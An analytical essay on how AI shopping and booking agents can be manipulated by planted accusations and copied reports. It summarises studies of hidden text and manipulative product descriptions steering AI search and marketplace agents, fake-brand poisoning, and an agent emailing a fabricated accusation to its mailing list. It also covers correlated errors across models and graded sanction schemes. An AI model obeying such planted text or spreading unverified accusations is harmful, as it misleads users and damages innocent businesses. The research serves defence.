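Early AI search engines were easy to steer. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr put 50 dummy web pages online and asked Bing's AI search to recommend products from them. Text addressed to the AI system, often invisible to human readers, made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend one fictitious camera as a comparable one. The researchers could also use a separate page to harm other sites, getting Bing to cite only their chosen news site in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of those successes, Bing's answer didn't mention the separate page.

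Text can persuade a model without containing instructions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study in which Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that contradicted each other. The models favoured pages that closely matched the question, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. The survey also covers a 2026 experiment with 252,000 trials on six models, in which relevance and position largely determined which page a model cited first. An angry post about whether a hotel is racist could therefore influence a model more than a careful court document that never uses the word "racist".

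Some later models resist crude manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. One business added manipulative text to its own description. Some versions had fake awards or invented customer reviews, while others attacked rivals with warnings of food poisoning nearby or a false emergency notice about a health closure and a fraud investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored practically all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

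Subtler claims are harder for agents to resist. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked agents to choose between two software packages. One publisher had added a false sentence to its package's description, for example that the other package was no longer under development. The sentence contained no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch it. Across thirteen agents, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and individual agents ranged from none to almost all. Newer or larger models aren't necessarily safer. In a related test where the agent had to start the installation, GPT-5.5 never chose the dishonest publisher's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 60% of cases.

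Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested how often AI models recommend fake brands that appear in web search results. They took real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, and asked twelve models for recommendations. When the three top-ranked pages carried the fake brand, the models recommended it in 13% to 74% of cases. When they changed only the top page, the most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand 27% of the time. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed companies that had used fake reviews to get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese AI assistants within hours.

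Luo and Chen's fake brands succeeded most often where models had the least information about the real businesses, on average in 82% of the tests about restaurants and 23% of those about phones and computers. If accusations work the same way, small local restaurants are more exposed to planted claims than national chains. Widespread manipulation might also favour the chains. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a brand with fabricated claims of authority reliably beat the best-known brand in head-to-head comparisons, but once every brand used such claims, the model went back to recommending the best-known one.

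None of these experiments planted an accusation of discrimination, and there seems to be no published test of one. A model may handle accusations of racism more carefully than claims about software because its developer trained it to avoid defamation, or it may react more strongly because its developer trained it to oppose racism. The success rate for planted discrimination claims could therefore be higher or lower than 50.7%.

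An agent can also pass on a planted claim. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posing as an agent's owner gave it a fabricated accusation against a person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes a test in which a planted review is designed to make an agent post a false safety warning about a seller's product. Another agent that finds the email or the warning may mistake it for a new report.

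### Why ten copies are one piece of evidence

The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times likelier the report is if the business discriminates than if it doesn't. In the earlier example, the ratio for an accusation was six and the prior probability was 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. To combine several reports, the agent multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

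If ten guests who don't know each other describe ten separate incidents, the odds that the hotel discriminates are 1/9 × 6¹⁰, or about 6.7 million to one.

Suppose one guest makes an accusation and nine websites reprint it without checking. They would have reprinted it whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of one. The odds are 1/9 × 6 × 1⁹ = 6/9, a probability of 40%, the same as after the first report. If a competitor planted all ten reports and would have done so whether or not the hotel discriminated, even the first has a ratio of one, and the probability stays at 10%.

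*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English-language news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Ten copies had less effect than three, but both models still accepted far more claims than after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that chance could explain, but it accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording. When the researchers added a note that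 the identical reports came from one news agency story, Gemini accepted none of the claims. The same note made little difference to the two smaller models.

Repetition can outweigh an official source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from different sources. The models generally favored claims from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 favored it over the government's, even if both copies came from the same account.

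Many real reports are only partly independent. For example, three reporters might each interview the same guest and notice different things. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get, depending on how closely their errors are correlated. The last column below applies their weights to the hotel. It is only a rough guide, because they calculated the weights for reports that are right 65% of the time.

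| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the hotel discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.0 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.0 | 40% |

Telling an agent to count each source once is therefore too simple. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction almost perfectly, but following it made their answers less accurate when the reports had independent errors. An agent should count witnesses instead of publications. If one newspaper article quotes two guests who stayed at the hotel on different nights and have never met, the agent should count two accusations.

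### What each defence costs real victims

Most ways of stopping planted claims also stop some true ones.

| Defence | What still gets through | Real victims it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim to its origin | Several people who coordinate their stories without copying | People who have to stay anonymous |
| Require an official record | A lawsuit filed in bad faith | People who never made an official complaint |
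| Require a verified purchase | A rival who pays for one night | Guests the hotel turned away |
| Wait before acting | A patient campaign | Guests who book during the wait |

Tracing a claim is probably the least demanding check for victims, because they need to give an identifiable account, not documents. But a cleaner who posts anonymously for fear of losing her job may not be able to do that safely. Tracing can also miss copies. The text-matching software that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three AI models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a later article adds any new names of people, places or organisations, caught most of the rewrites. When the researchers used both tests and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from about 60% to 9% for plain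 copies and to 34% for rewrites with invented details. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

Official records are the hardest evidence to fake, but the agent has to open them and not rely on a message that mentions them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing confirms where the message came from. But most victims of workplace harassment never tell a manager, so an agent that insists on official records will miss most harassment. Schuster and colleagues also warn that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, and that marginalised people can be more credible than the institutions that drown out their accounts.

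Proof of purchase is useful when judging reviews of a mattress, but it is a terrible requirement for accusations of discrimination because it excludes people who were refused service. If a hotel falsely tells a Black traveller that it has no rooms, the traveller has no receipt, while the white guests who enjoyed their stay all have one. An agent that reads only verified reviews would see those guests' praise and miss the traveller's complaint.

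Waiting helps when a story has just gone viral, because Yelp's moderators often remove the second-hand reviews within weeks. It helps much less with an accusation that has been online for a year, and someone who needs a room tonight can't wait.

In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a market in which buyers' agents pay small sums for verified information, and reviewers lose reputation and income if later events contradict them. They haven't tested it. It might work for a used car, because a hidden fault eventually shows. But later events are unlikely to prove what a clerk said to one guest, and a hotel that discriminates won't sell evidence of it.

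Louck and colleagues suggest that an agent ignore what a seller writes about its competitors. Under their rule, a publisher may describe its own product but not a rival's, so the agent can delete a claim about a rival without finding out whether it is true. This stopped most of the manipulation in their tests, whereas telling the model who had written each description didn't help. The rule seems good for sellers' own pages, but if an agent applied it to everybody, it would delete every victim's accusation, because victims are also describing somebody else's business. The rule also fails when a rival poses as a guest.

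Telling a model to be more sceptical can backfire. When Luo and Chen told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, the models recommended the fake brand 10.5 percentage points more often on average. Accepting only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages filtered out 90% of the fakes, but discarded between half and three-quarters of the legitimate recommendations. A similar rule for accusations would accept a planted story with nine copies and ignore a real complaint made by only one victim.

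### When suspicion protects the discriminator

Planted accusations hurt real victims even if they fool nobody, because they make genuine accusations weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 75 of 1,000 firms faced accusations, and 30 of those 75 discriminated. Suppose people now plant accusations against one in twenty of the remaining firms, regardless of whether they discriminate. That adds about 46 accused firms, only three or four of which discriminate, so the probability that an accused firm discriminates falls from 40% to 28%. An agent that can't tell planted accusations from real ones, and warns users only when that probability is at least 33%, should then stop warning them about any of the accused firms, including the 30 discriminating firms with genuine accusers.

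However, an agent that rejects every accusation without documents can miss most real victims. Suppose that 40 of 100 accusations are true, and that ten of the true ones and three of the false ones come with documents such as a recording or an email. An agent that acts only on these 13 will be right 77% of the time, but it will ignore 30 of the 40 real victims. Each of the 87 accusations it ignores still has a 34% chance of being true, because most victims don't have documents either. In this example, that is far too low to justify refusing to buy but just high enough to justify a warning. If the agent instead treats the lack of documents as proof of innocence, a hotel can discriminate safely as long as its staff put nothing in writing.

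The agent also has to be suspicious of denials. A hotel that turns away Black guests can claim that a competitor invented the story, which is no harder than inventing one. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries and asked one of them, GPT-5.2, to rate how readily the bargainers believed claims they couldn't check, from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. When the other side knew an agent's limit price but the agent didn't know theirs, the agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, even though the other side was usually misleading them. These claims were about prices, but an agent could be just as credulous when a hotel denies that it discriminates.

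The US federal rule against fake reviews partly addresses this danger, because it also forbids anyone to use groundless legal threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to get a review removed. In 2025, Yelp placed alerts on six businesses after receiving evidence that they may have been abusing the legal system, mostly to suppress reviews.

An agent should discount an accusation as planted only if it finds some sign of planting, such as copied wording, an author who works for a rival or a demand for money. If it finds none, it still has one unconfirmed accusation against the business, and any claim by the owner that a jealous competitor planted it is also unconfirmed.

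## When many agents avoid the same business

If one agent avoids a hotel because of a false accusation, the hotel loses only that agent's customers, but if nearly every agent does, the hotel may have to close. This can happen without the agents communicating. Many of them run on the same few models, search the same web and follow similar rules, so they can all avoid the same business while each appears to decide alone.

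### What agents choose from the same shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop to study how AI agents choose products. In each trial, a model saw one page with eight products of the same kind, such as office lamps or mousepads, and picked one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each.

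Each model concentrated its purchases on a few products, and some others hardly sold. The most purchased products differed between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed with updates. While Allouah and colleagues were working on the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. Market shares shifted dramatically, and the model went from avoiding the top row to preferring it. A seller could lose customers this way without changing anything, and might never learn why.

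The models had different favourites but mostly reacted to a product's features in the same direction. The table applies the researchers' estimates to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
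| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Rating falls by 0.1 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Rivals' review counts double | 8% | 6% | 7% |

So agents with quite different tastes could still stop booking a hotel at the same time if its rating fell or a booking site withdrew its endorsement. The endorsement had an even larger effect when the models read a plain list of product data instead of a web page, raising the 10% to between 56% and 73%.

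These models are old by late 2026. In a later poster under the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describe similar patterns, but give no figures. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found a strong reaction to ratings in a larger group of models. In 14 of 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points, far more than it did among human shoppers.

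It is less clear how much position matters. In the simulated market run by Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) suggests that for some models position matters little unless the offers are otherwise equal. Agents nearly always took the first of several identical products at the same price, but the price-sensitive models would pay at most about 3% extra for it. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. Rank had less effect on which listings the agents inspected than on which ones people did, and the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. If a marketplace moves an accused hotel from first place to the middle of its list, even agents that have never heard of the accusation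 will therefore probably book it less often.

The simulated shop contained no accusations, and the models didn't read reviews or look beyond one page. Agents may differ more about accusations than about ratings, just as they differed widely over the false software claims that Louck and colleagues tested.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they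 came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are tempting. The measure also doesn't work for accusations, because "Does this innocent hotel discriminate?" has only one wrong answer, so two agents that both get it wrong always agree. A more relevant measure for the hotel is how often a second agent errs when the first one has.

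A simulated job market in the same paper comes closer to answering that. Up to twenty employers ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If twenty employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. If all twenty had used one model, 75% would have got none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the result suggests that employers using many different models are still far from judging applicants independently.

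Reusens and colleagues attribute the similarity to overlapping training data and to similar designs and methods of shaping models' behaviour. Agents judging an accusation may also rely on the same evidence, since even two models with nothing in common can find the same Reddit post about the nonexistent Wolf River lawsuit.

### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

The theory of shared algorithms began with hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two employers who each hire one person, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, whoever hires second has to take its second choice. Under fairly general conditions, that employer would do better with an independent ranking that is just as accurate. This is because when the two rankings disagree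 about the best candidate, the independent ranking's first choice is on average better than the algorithm's second choice.

If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the employers' own rankings, both employers can end up with worse hires when they both use it. Each still prefers the algorithm, whatever the other does, because part of the harm falls on the other employer, who has to choose from weaker candidates.

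Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, are concerned with the applicants instead. They say that a person whom every decision-maker rejects has suffered a systemic failure, and they measure how far a market exceeds the rate expected by chance:

*H* = (share of people whom everyone rejects) / (product of the decision-makers' separate rejection rates).

A value of 1 means rejections overlap no more than chance would predict. In the experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably rejected the same people more often. Systems built on the same underlying model did so only sometimes, depending on how the researchers had adapted it. Two agents that run on the same model may therefore judge a hotel differently.

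Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that such overlap can make an arbitrary decision morally wrong because of its scale. An employer that rejects someone for a silly reason, such as the typeface of their CV, usually does them no serious wrong, since the next employer won't care about typefaces. But when all employers use the same algorithm, that reason shuts the person out of work. The same reasoning explains why a developer whose agent steers ten thousand guests away from a hotel owes the hotel reasons, even if a single guest would not.

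Raghavan has since become more sceptical. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whomever the employers choose. A shared algorithm may change which ten, but not how many, because an employer whose first choice has taken another job must move down its list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

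That defence is much weaker for businesses, because customers don't have to be spread across all of them. If a town's three hotels all have spare rooms, agents can send everyone to two of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can increase in such cases and give the example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. They expect competition to help, because nobody would watch a dozen identical ceremonies. Competition may help an accused hotel less, because most customers don't know that their agents have left it out.

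A job applicant also needs only one acceptance, so four rejections out of five would hardly matter. A hotel has to pay its staff and its mortgage, and almost any hotel would close if it lost four-fifths of its guests. Counting only the businesses that every agent avoids therefore understates the problem.

A hotel's moral claim, however, is weaker than a person's. Travellers still find beds and rival hotels gain what the accused one loses, so total sales barely change. The owners and staff of an innocent hotel are the ones with a serious complaint, especially if the hotel is small.

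### Five agents and an innocent firm

Suppose five agents each serve a fifth of a firm's customers, and each flags 2% of innocent firms and refuses to buy from them. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five flag a given innocent firm is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If they share a source and a rule, they make the same mistakes and the probability is 2%, which makes *H* about six million. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 innocent firms.

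| Customers lost | Firms, independent agents | Firms, shared source and rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,039 | 9,800 |
| One-fifth | 922 | 0 |
| Two-fifths | 38 | 0 |
| Three-fifths or more | about 1 | 200, which lose everyone |

In both cases, the agents wrongly flag firms 1,000 times, an average of 0.1 flags per firm. Independent agents spread these flags over 961 firms, most of which can probably survive. When the agents share a rule, all 1,000 flags fall on the same 200 firms, and those firms close.

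However, if a restaurant can't survive losing even a fifth of its customers, independent agents close 961 restaurants, while the shared rule closes 200. Spreading mistakes across agents helps only when a business can survive losing any one agent's customers. If one agent serves 80% of customers, having four small independent competitors makes little difference.

Even if only one in twenty of each agent's false flags comes from a source that all five trust, and the rest are independent, about ten of the 10,000 firms lose all their customers. If all the false flags were independent, practically none would.

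### When a sanction looks like evidence

Agents that react to each other's refusals can become too confident that a business discriminates. Suppose one accusation makes it 40% probable that a hotel discriminates, and a cautious agent refuses to book it and publishes the refusal. A second agent that treats the refusal as another independent accusation will raise the probability to 80%. If it also publishes a refusal, a third agent that counts the accusation and both refusals will reach 96%. But refusals based on the first accusation add no more evidence than reprints of it would, so the probability should have stayed at 40%.

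Falling sales can have the same effect without any agent publishing anything. A hotel that loses guests gets fewer new reviews, and if it lays off cleaners, its rating may drop. In the simulated shop, a fall of 0.1 in a product's rating reduced its sales by between a third and a half. An agent may then see that the hotel is poorly rated and that other people avoid it, and find the accusation easier to believe.

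If nobody books, the hotel also loses the chance to clear itself, because no Black guest can report a pleasant stay. Hedden and Raghavan say this failure to explore is perhaps the best objection to shared algorithms. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an early run of bad luck, everyone who sees that record may abandon it for good. When they split people into groups that couldn't see each other's results, society identified the better option more often, because some groups kept trying it.

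Their model also suggests that the problem is avoidable if some people have different tastes or ignore recommendations, because these people may produce enough new information for everybody. A hotel that still gets guests who book by phone can recover more easily than one that depends entirely on agents.

### Keeping mistakes apart

The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is for agents not to count other agents' sanctions as evidence. If the first agent found a court judgment, it can pass that on for the second agent to read. This prevents the jump from 40% to 96% and does almost no harm to real victims. But it doesn't help if all the agents made the same mistake at the start.

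Independent sources would reduce those shared mistakes, but often there are none because only one guest saw what happened. When agents have different evidence, combining it before anyone acts is usually better. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, employers who averaged their separate estimates into one shared ranking hired better people than employers who each used only their own estimates.

Suppose the five agents avoid a firm only when at least three of them have independently flagged it. They will then wrongly avoid fewer than one in 10,000 innocent firms. If each agent detects 60% of the guilty firms, the majority will detect 68%. But if each detects only 30%, which seems more realistic when few victims have documents, the majority will detect 16%, so the rule may miss most firms that discriminate.

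Creel favours random variation. Agents that share a rule could each refuse a flagged hotel for a randomly chosen half of their users, so that an innocent hotel keeps half its guests and still gets reviews. But the users bear the risk, and it would be indefensible to let a random number decide whether a Black traveller is sent to a hotel that may turn him away, or whether he is told about the accusation. Randomness is more acceptable for small changes in ranking, when the evidence is close to the threshold and the user has no particular reason to fear the hotel.

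A limit on withdrawn demand protects an innocent business more reliably. Each developer could let its agent, acting on its own judgement, steer away at most 20% of the customers it would otherwise have sent to any one business. If every developer did this, no business would lose more than 20% of those customers to agents' judgements, however closely the agents agreed. The developers wouldn't have to share data or reach an agreement, which could itself raise problems under competition law. Boycotts that users have asked for shouldn't count towards the limit, because those are the users' own decisions. But a guilty business would also keep at least 80% of the customers who left the choice to their agents, so the limit makes most sense while the evidence is weak.

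### When a boycott needs coordination

Boycott organisers could object that these remedies would stop agents from doing any good. A hotel that turns away Black guests can ignore the loss of a few customers. The Black residents of Claiborne County put pressure on local merchants by acting together, and a rule that sent a random half of them back to the shops would have ruined their boycott.

The standard of proof can account for this. Suppose that for one agent acting alone, a false sanction is as bad as a missed one, so the threshold is 50%. If all five agents act together, they may do five times as much good against a guilty hotel but twenty times as much harm to an innocent one, because it closes. The threshold is then 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. But if a guilty hotel changes only when it loses all its guests, the good may also be twenty times as great, and the threshold returns to 50%. Joint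 action therefore requires more proof only if it increases the harm to innocent businesses more than the good done against guilty ones. That seems likely when the accusation is about one past incident, and less likely when a hotel openly continues to discriminate.

Unlike agents that share a model, the boycotters in Claiborne County also knew their grievances at first hand and made public demands, so people could tell what would end the boycott. When agents avoid a hotel because they have all made the same inference, thousands of lost bookings may result from a single judgement, and the hotel has nobody to negotiate with. Coordination is easier to defend when it follows separate judgements or a formal decision, as when development banks enforce each other's bans on corrupt contractors.

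Users can also coordinate a boycott through their agents. If a million people hear that a hotel has been accused of discrimination and each tells an agent not to book it, the agents should generally obey, even if the hotel closes as a result. The same false story may have misled all of these users, but an agent that knows of evidence against it can tell its user before carrying out the instruction.

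## Graded and expiring sanctions

For years, when one development bank has barred a company for fraud or corruption, others have often barred it too. The World Bank, which finances public projects in poorer countries, publishes a lot about how it sanctions companies. It has had to decide how severe each sanction should be and when it should end, and an AI agent faces the same two questions when it stops booking a hotel accused of discrimination. However, the Bank's sanctions have nothing to do with discrimination, and its investigators can inspect a contractor's books, which an agent can't.

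### How the World Bank bars a company

Suppose a construction firm wins a Bank-financed contract with a forged certificate. Under the World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023), the case goes through five steps:

1. Investigation. The Bank's integrity office gathers evidence and passes it to a separate official, the Suspension and Debarment Officer. It has to include anything that helps the firm.
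2. Notice. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, the firm receives the accusations, nearly all the evidence and a recommended sanction.
3. Temporary suspension. If the recommended ban is longer than six months, the firm can't win Bank-financed contracts while the case continues. In serious cases a suspension can begin before the investigation ends, but it lapses if the investigators don't file their case within a year at most.
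4. Response. The firm has 30 days to ask the officer to drop the case or reduce the sanction, and 90 days to appeal. If it doesn't appeal, the recommended sanction takes effect.
5. Appeal. The Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the Bank, considers the case afresh and publishes a decision with reasons. No further appeal is possible.

The officer and the Board both ask whether it is "more likely than not" that the firm did what the investigators allege. Once the investigators have shown that, the firm has to show the opposite. "More likely than not" means a threshold of about 50%, which makes sense if a false sanction is as bad as a missed one. That may be true for the Bank, since a corrupt contractor can build a school that falls down, and a firm the Bank has barred can still work for other customers. It is less plausible when the firm is a small hotel that depends on agents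 for most of its bookings.

The threshold is the same for every sanction, so a reprimand and a ten-year ban need equally strong evidence. The Bank varies the severity according to how bad the misconduct was. The main outcomes, from the World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024), are:

| Outcome | Effect on the firm | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of reprimand | Public criticism only | Minor or isolated misconduct |
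| Conditional non-debarment | It can keep bidding if it meets conditions | A firm that has already put much of the problem right |
| Debarment | A ban for a fixed period | Conditions would serve no purpose, for example because the culprit has left |
| Debarment with conditional release | A ban for a minimum period, which continues until the firm meets conditions | The default, starting at three years |
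| Indefinite debarment | A ban with no end date | Severe misconduct and no reasonable hope of reform |

Officials then adjust the three years. They can add one to five years for severe misconduct, which includes senior managers' involvement, and up to ten for a previous offence. They can take off up to half if the firm corrected the problem voluntarily, and up to half if it cooperated. For example, if a senior manager took part in a fraud, officials might add two years, then cut the total by 40% because the firm investigated itself and dismissed him, which brings the ban back to three years. Officials can depart from all these figures.

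A sanction can also change by itself. In the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 142* (2024), the Board gave a company three years and nine months to meet the conditions of its sanction. If the company misses the deadline, a ban of at least one year begins automatically.

The Bank publishes the name of every firm it sanctions, but not the names of those the Board clears. It posts temporary suspensions on a separate website for its clients. An agent could similarly pause its own bookings over a serious accusation without telling other agents.

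### When other banks join in

Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks enforce each other's bans. A ban generally qualifies if it lasts more than one year, according to CovAfrica's *What Companies Need to Know About World Bank and African Development Bank* (2018).

This cut-off makes a small difference in a ban's length very important. In September 2026 the African Development Bank barred a Chinese construction company for 13 months for fraud (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Debars China Railway 20th Bureau Group Corporation Ltd*, 2026). If the ban had been two months shorter, the company could probably have kept bidding for the other four banks' projects. The next day the same bank treated another fraud much more leniently, letting the firm keep bidding while it sets up a compliance programme (allAfrica, *African Development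 Bank Imposes a 12-Month Conditional Non-Debarment On Keeps Construction Company*, 2026).

### What the figures show

In the year to June 2025 the World Bank received 4,268 complaints and opened 65 investigations of outside parties, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* lists 28 debarments and four conditional non-debarments that year. All 28 debarments had conditional release, with minimum periods from 15 months to nearly five and a half years. The Bank issued no reprimands. It has a wide range of sanctions, but it mostly uses debarment with conditional release and varies the minimum period.

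The Sanctions Board decided two cases that year and cleared the two firms and one individual involved. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the officer is wrong, but they show that an appeal can succeed even when both levels use the same standard of proof.

Of the 850 firms and individuals the Bank sanctioned between 2007 and 2025, half never contested the case, 31% settled, and the Board ruled on only 19%. Over the same period, 641 received a notice and 195 sent the officer an explanation. The officer dropped four of those 195 cases and reduced the recommended sanction in 40, or about one in five. An agent that never asks a business for its side will presumably miss some mitigating facts too.

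The most serious criticism of the system is that the punishment starts before the hearing. An appeal takes about ten months on average, so a firm that wins can still lose roughly a year of contracts. The firm also can't demand documents from the Bank or cross-examine witnesses. The other banks enforce bans that no appeal board has reviewed, so a firm can lose work from five banks because of a mistake in an uncontested case.

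Bans can also last much longer than their minimum. One state-owned road company was released in June 2025 after more than a decade. According to Mayer Brown, only 39% of those sanctioned by the Board since it began have been released. Some of the rest are still serving their minimum periods, and others may have gone out of business or stopped wanting the work, so the figure doesn't show that the conditions are too hard.

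A firm debarred by the World Bank has to serve the whole minimum period, even if it has already met every condition for release, unless its sanctions decision provides for early release. US government contractors can avoid a ban by showing that they are responsible now, because the government uses bans to protect itself, not to punish. The World Bank also wants to deter misconduct. An agent whose user only wants to avoid complicity in discrimination isn't trying to deter anyone, so it doesn't have that reason to keep avoiding a hotel that has changed.

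### Norway's option of watching first

Norway's state investment fund, known as the Oil Fund, could place a company under observation, a milder step than exclusion. ai-CIO's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* explains that the fund's Council on Ethics assessed companies, and the central bank, Norges Bank, could then exclude a company, observe it or use the fund's shares to press for change. During observation, the fund kept its shares while the council watched the company. This suited cases where it was unclear whether there were grounds for exclusion or how the company would behave in future.

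An agent could continue to book an accused hotel, tell the user why it has doubts, and check again in three months. The hotel would lose few bookings, and the agent might learn more.

Norway suspended the option in November 2025. Under interim rules, the council still passes information to Norges Bank but no longer advises on observation or exclusion (Council on Ethics, *Annual Report 2025*). In October 2026 an expert committee proposed that Norges Bank normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The government still had to consult on the report and make its own proposal (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Pressing for change is also harder for a shopping agent, because it owns no shares in the hotel.

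### A score that fades

The World Bank's system adjusts a sanction to the gravity of the wrong, but an agent also has to adjust to evidence that accumulates and ages. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to do this for buyers and sellers on sites such as eBay. With *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, a trader's score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to each trader's record, so a trader with no reports scores 50%. A trader with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10, or 80%.

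For an accused hotel, let *a* be the weight of evidence that it discriminates and *b* the weight of evidence that it doesn't. A hotel nobody has mentioned shouldn't start at 50%, so the two imaginary reports can be split into 0.2 against the hotel and 1.8 in its favour:

score = (*a* + 0.2) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

With no evidence, the score is 10%, the prior in the earlier example. One accusation with a weight of 1 raises it to 1.2/3, or 40%, as in that example.

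The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of discrimination is. It can be read roughly as the probability that the hotel would discriminate against the next Black guest. The width of the curve shows how uncertain that estimate is. Its standard deviation is

spread = √[score × (1 − score) / (*a* + *b* + 3)],

which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

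Businesses change, and as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the basic beta model assumes that they don't. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1:

new total = *λ* × old total + new evidence.

A reputation system for traders can multiply the weight of earlier reports by a factor *λ* each time a new report arrives, but a trader's old reports then keep their weight if nobody adds any more. For a hotel, it is better to apply the factor once a year. With *λ* = 0.8, evidence then loses half its weight in about three years.

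### One hotel at four dates

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent warns its user if the score is above 33%, asks before booking above 50% and refuses above 80%. An ordinary accusation counts as 1 and an official finding as 8.

| Date | New evidence | *a* | *b* | Score | Spread | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | A guest says the hotel turned him away because he is Black | 1 | 0 | 40% | 24 points | Warn |
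| June 2022 | A guest with no connection to him says the same | 1.8 | 0 | 53% | 23 points | Ask first |
| June 2023 | A state agency hears both sides and finds that the hotel turned the second guest away because of race | 8.64 | 0 | 83% | 11 points | Refuse |
| June 2026 | An independent monitor makes ten test visits and finds that the hotel treats Black and white guests equally | 4.42 | 10 | 28% | 11 points | Book normally |

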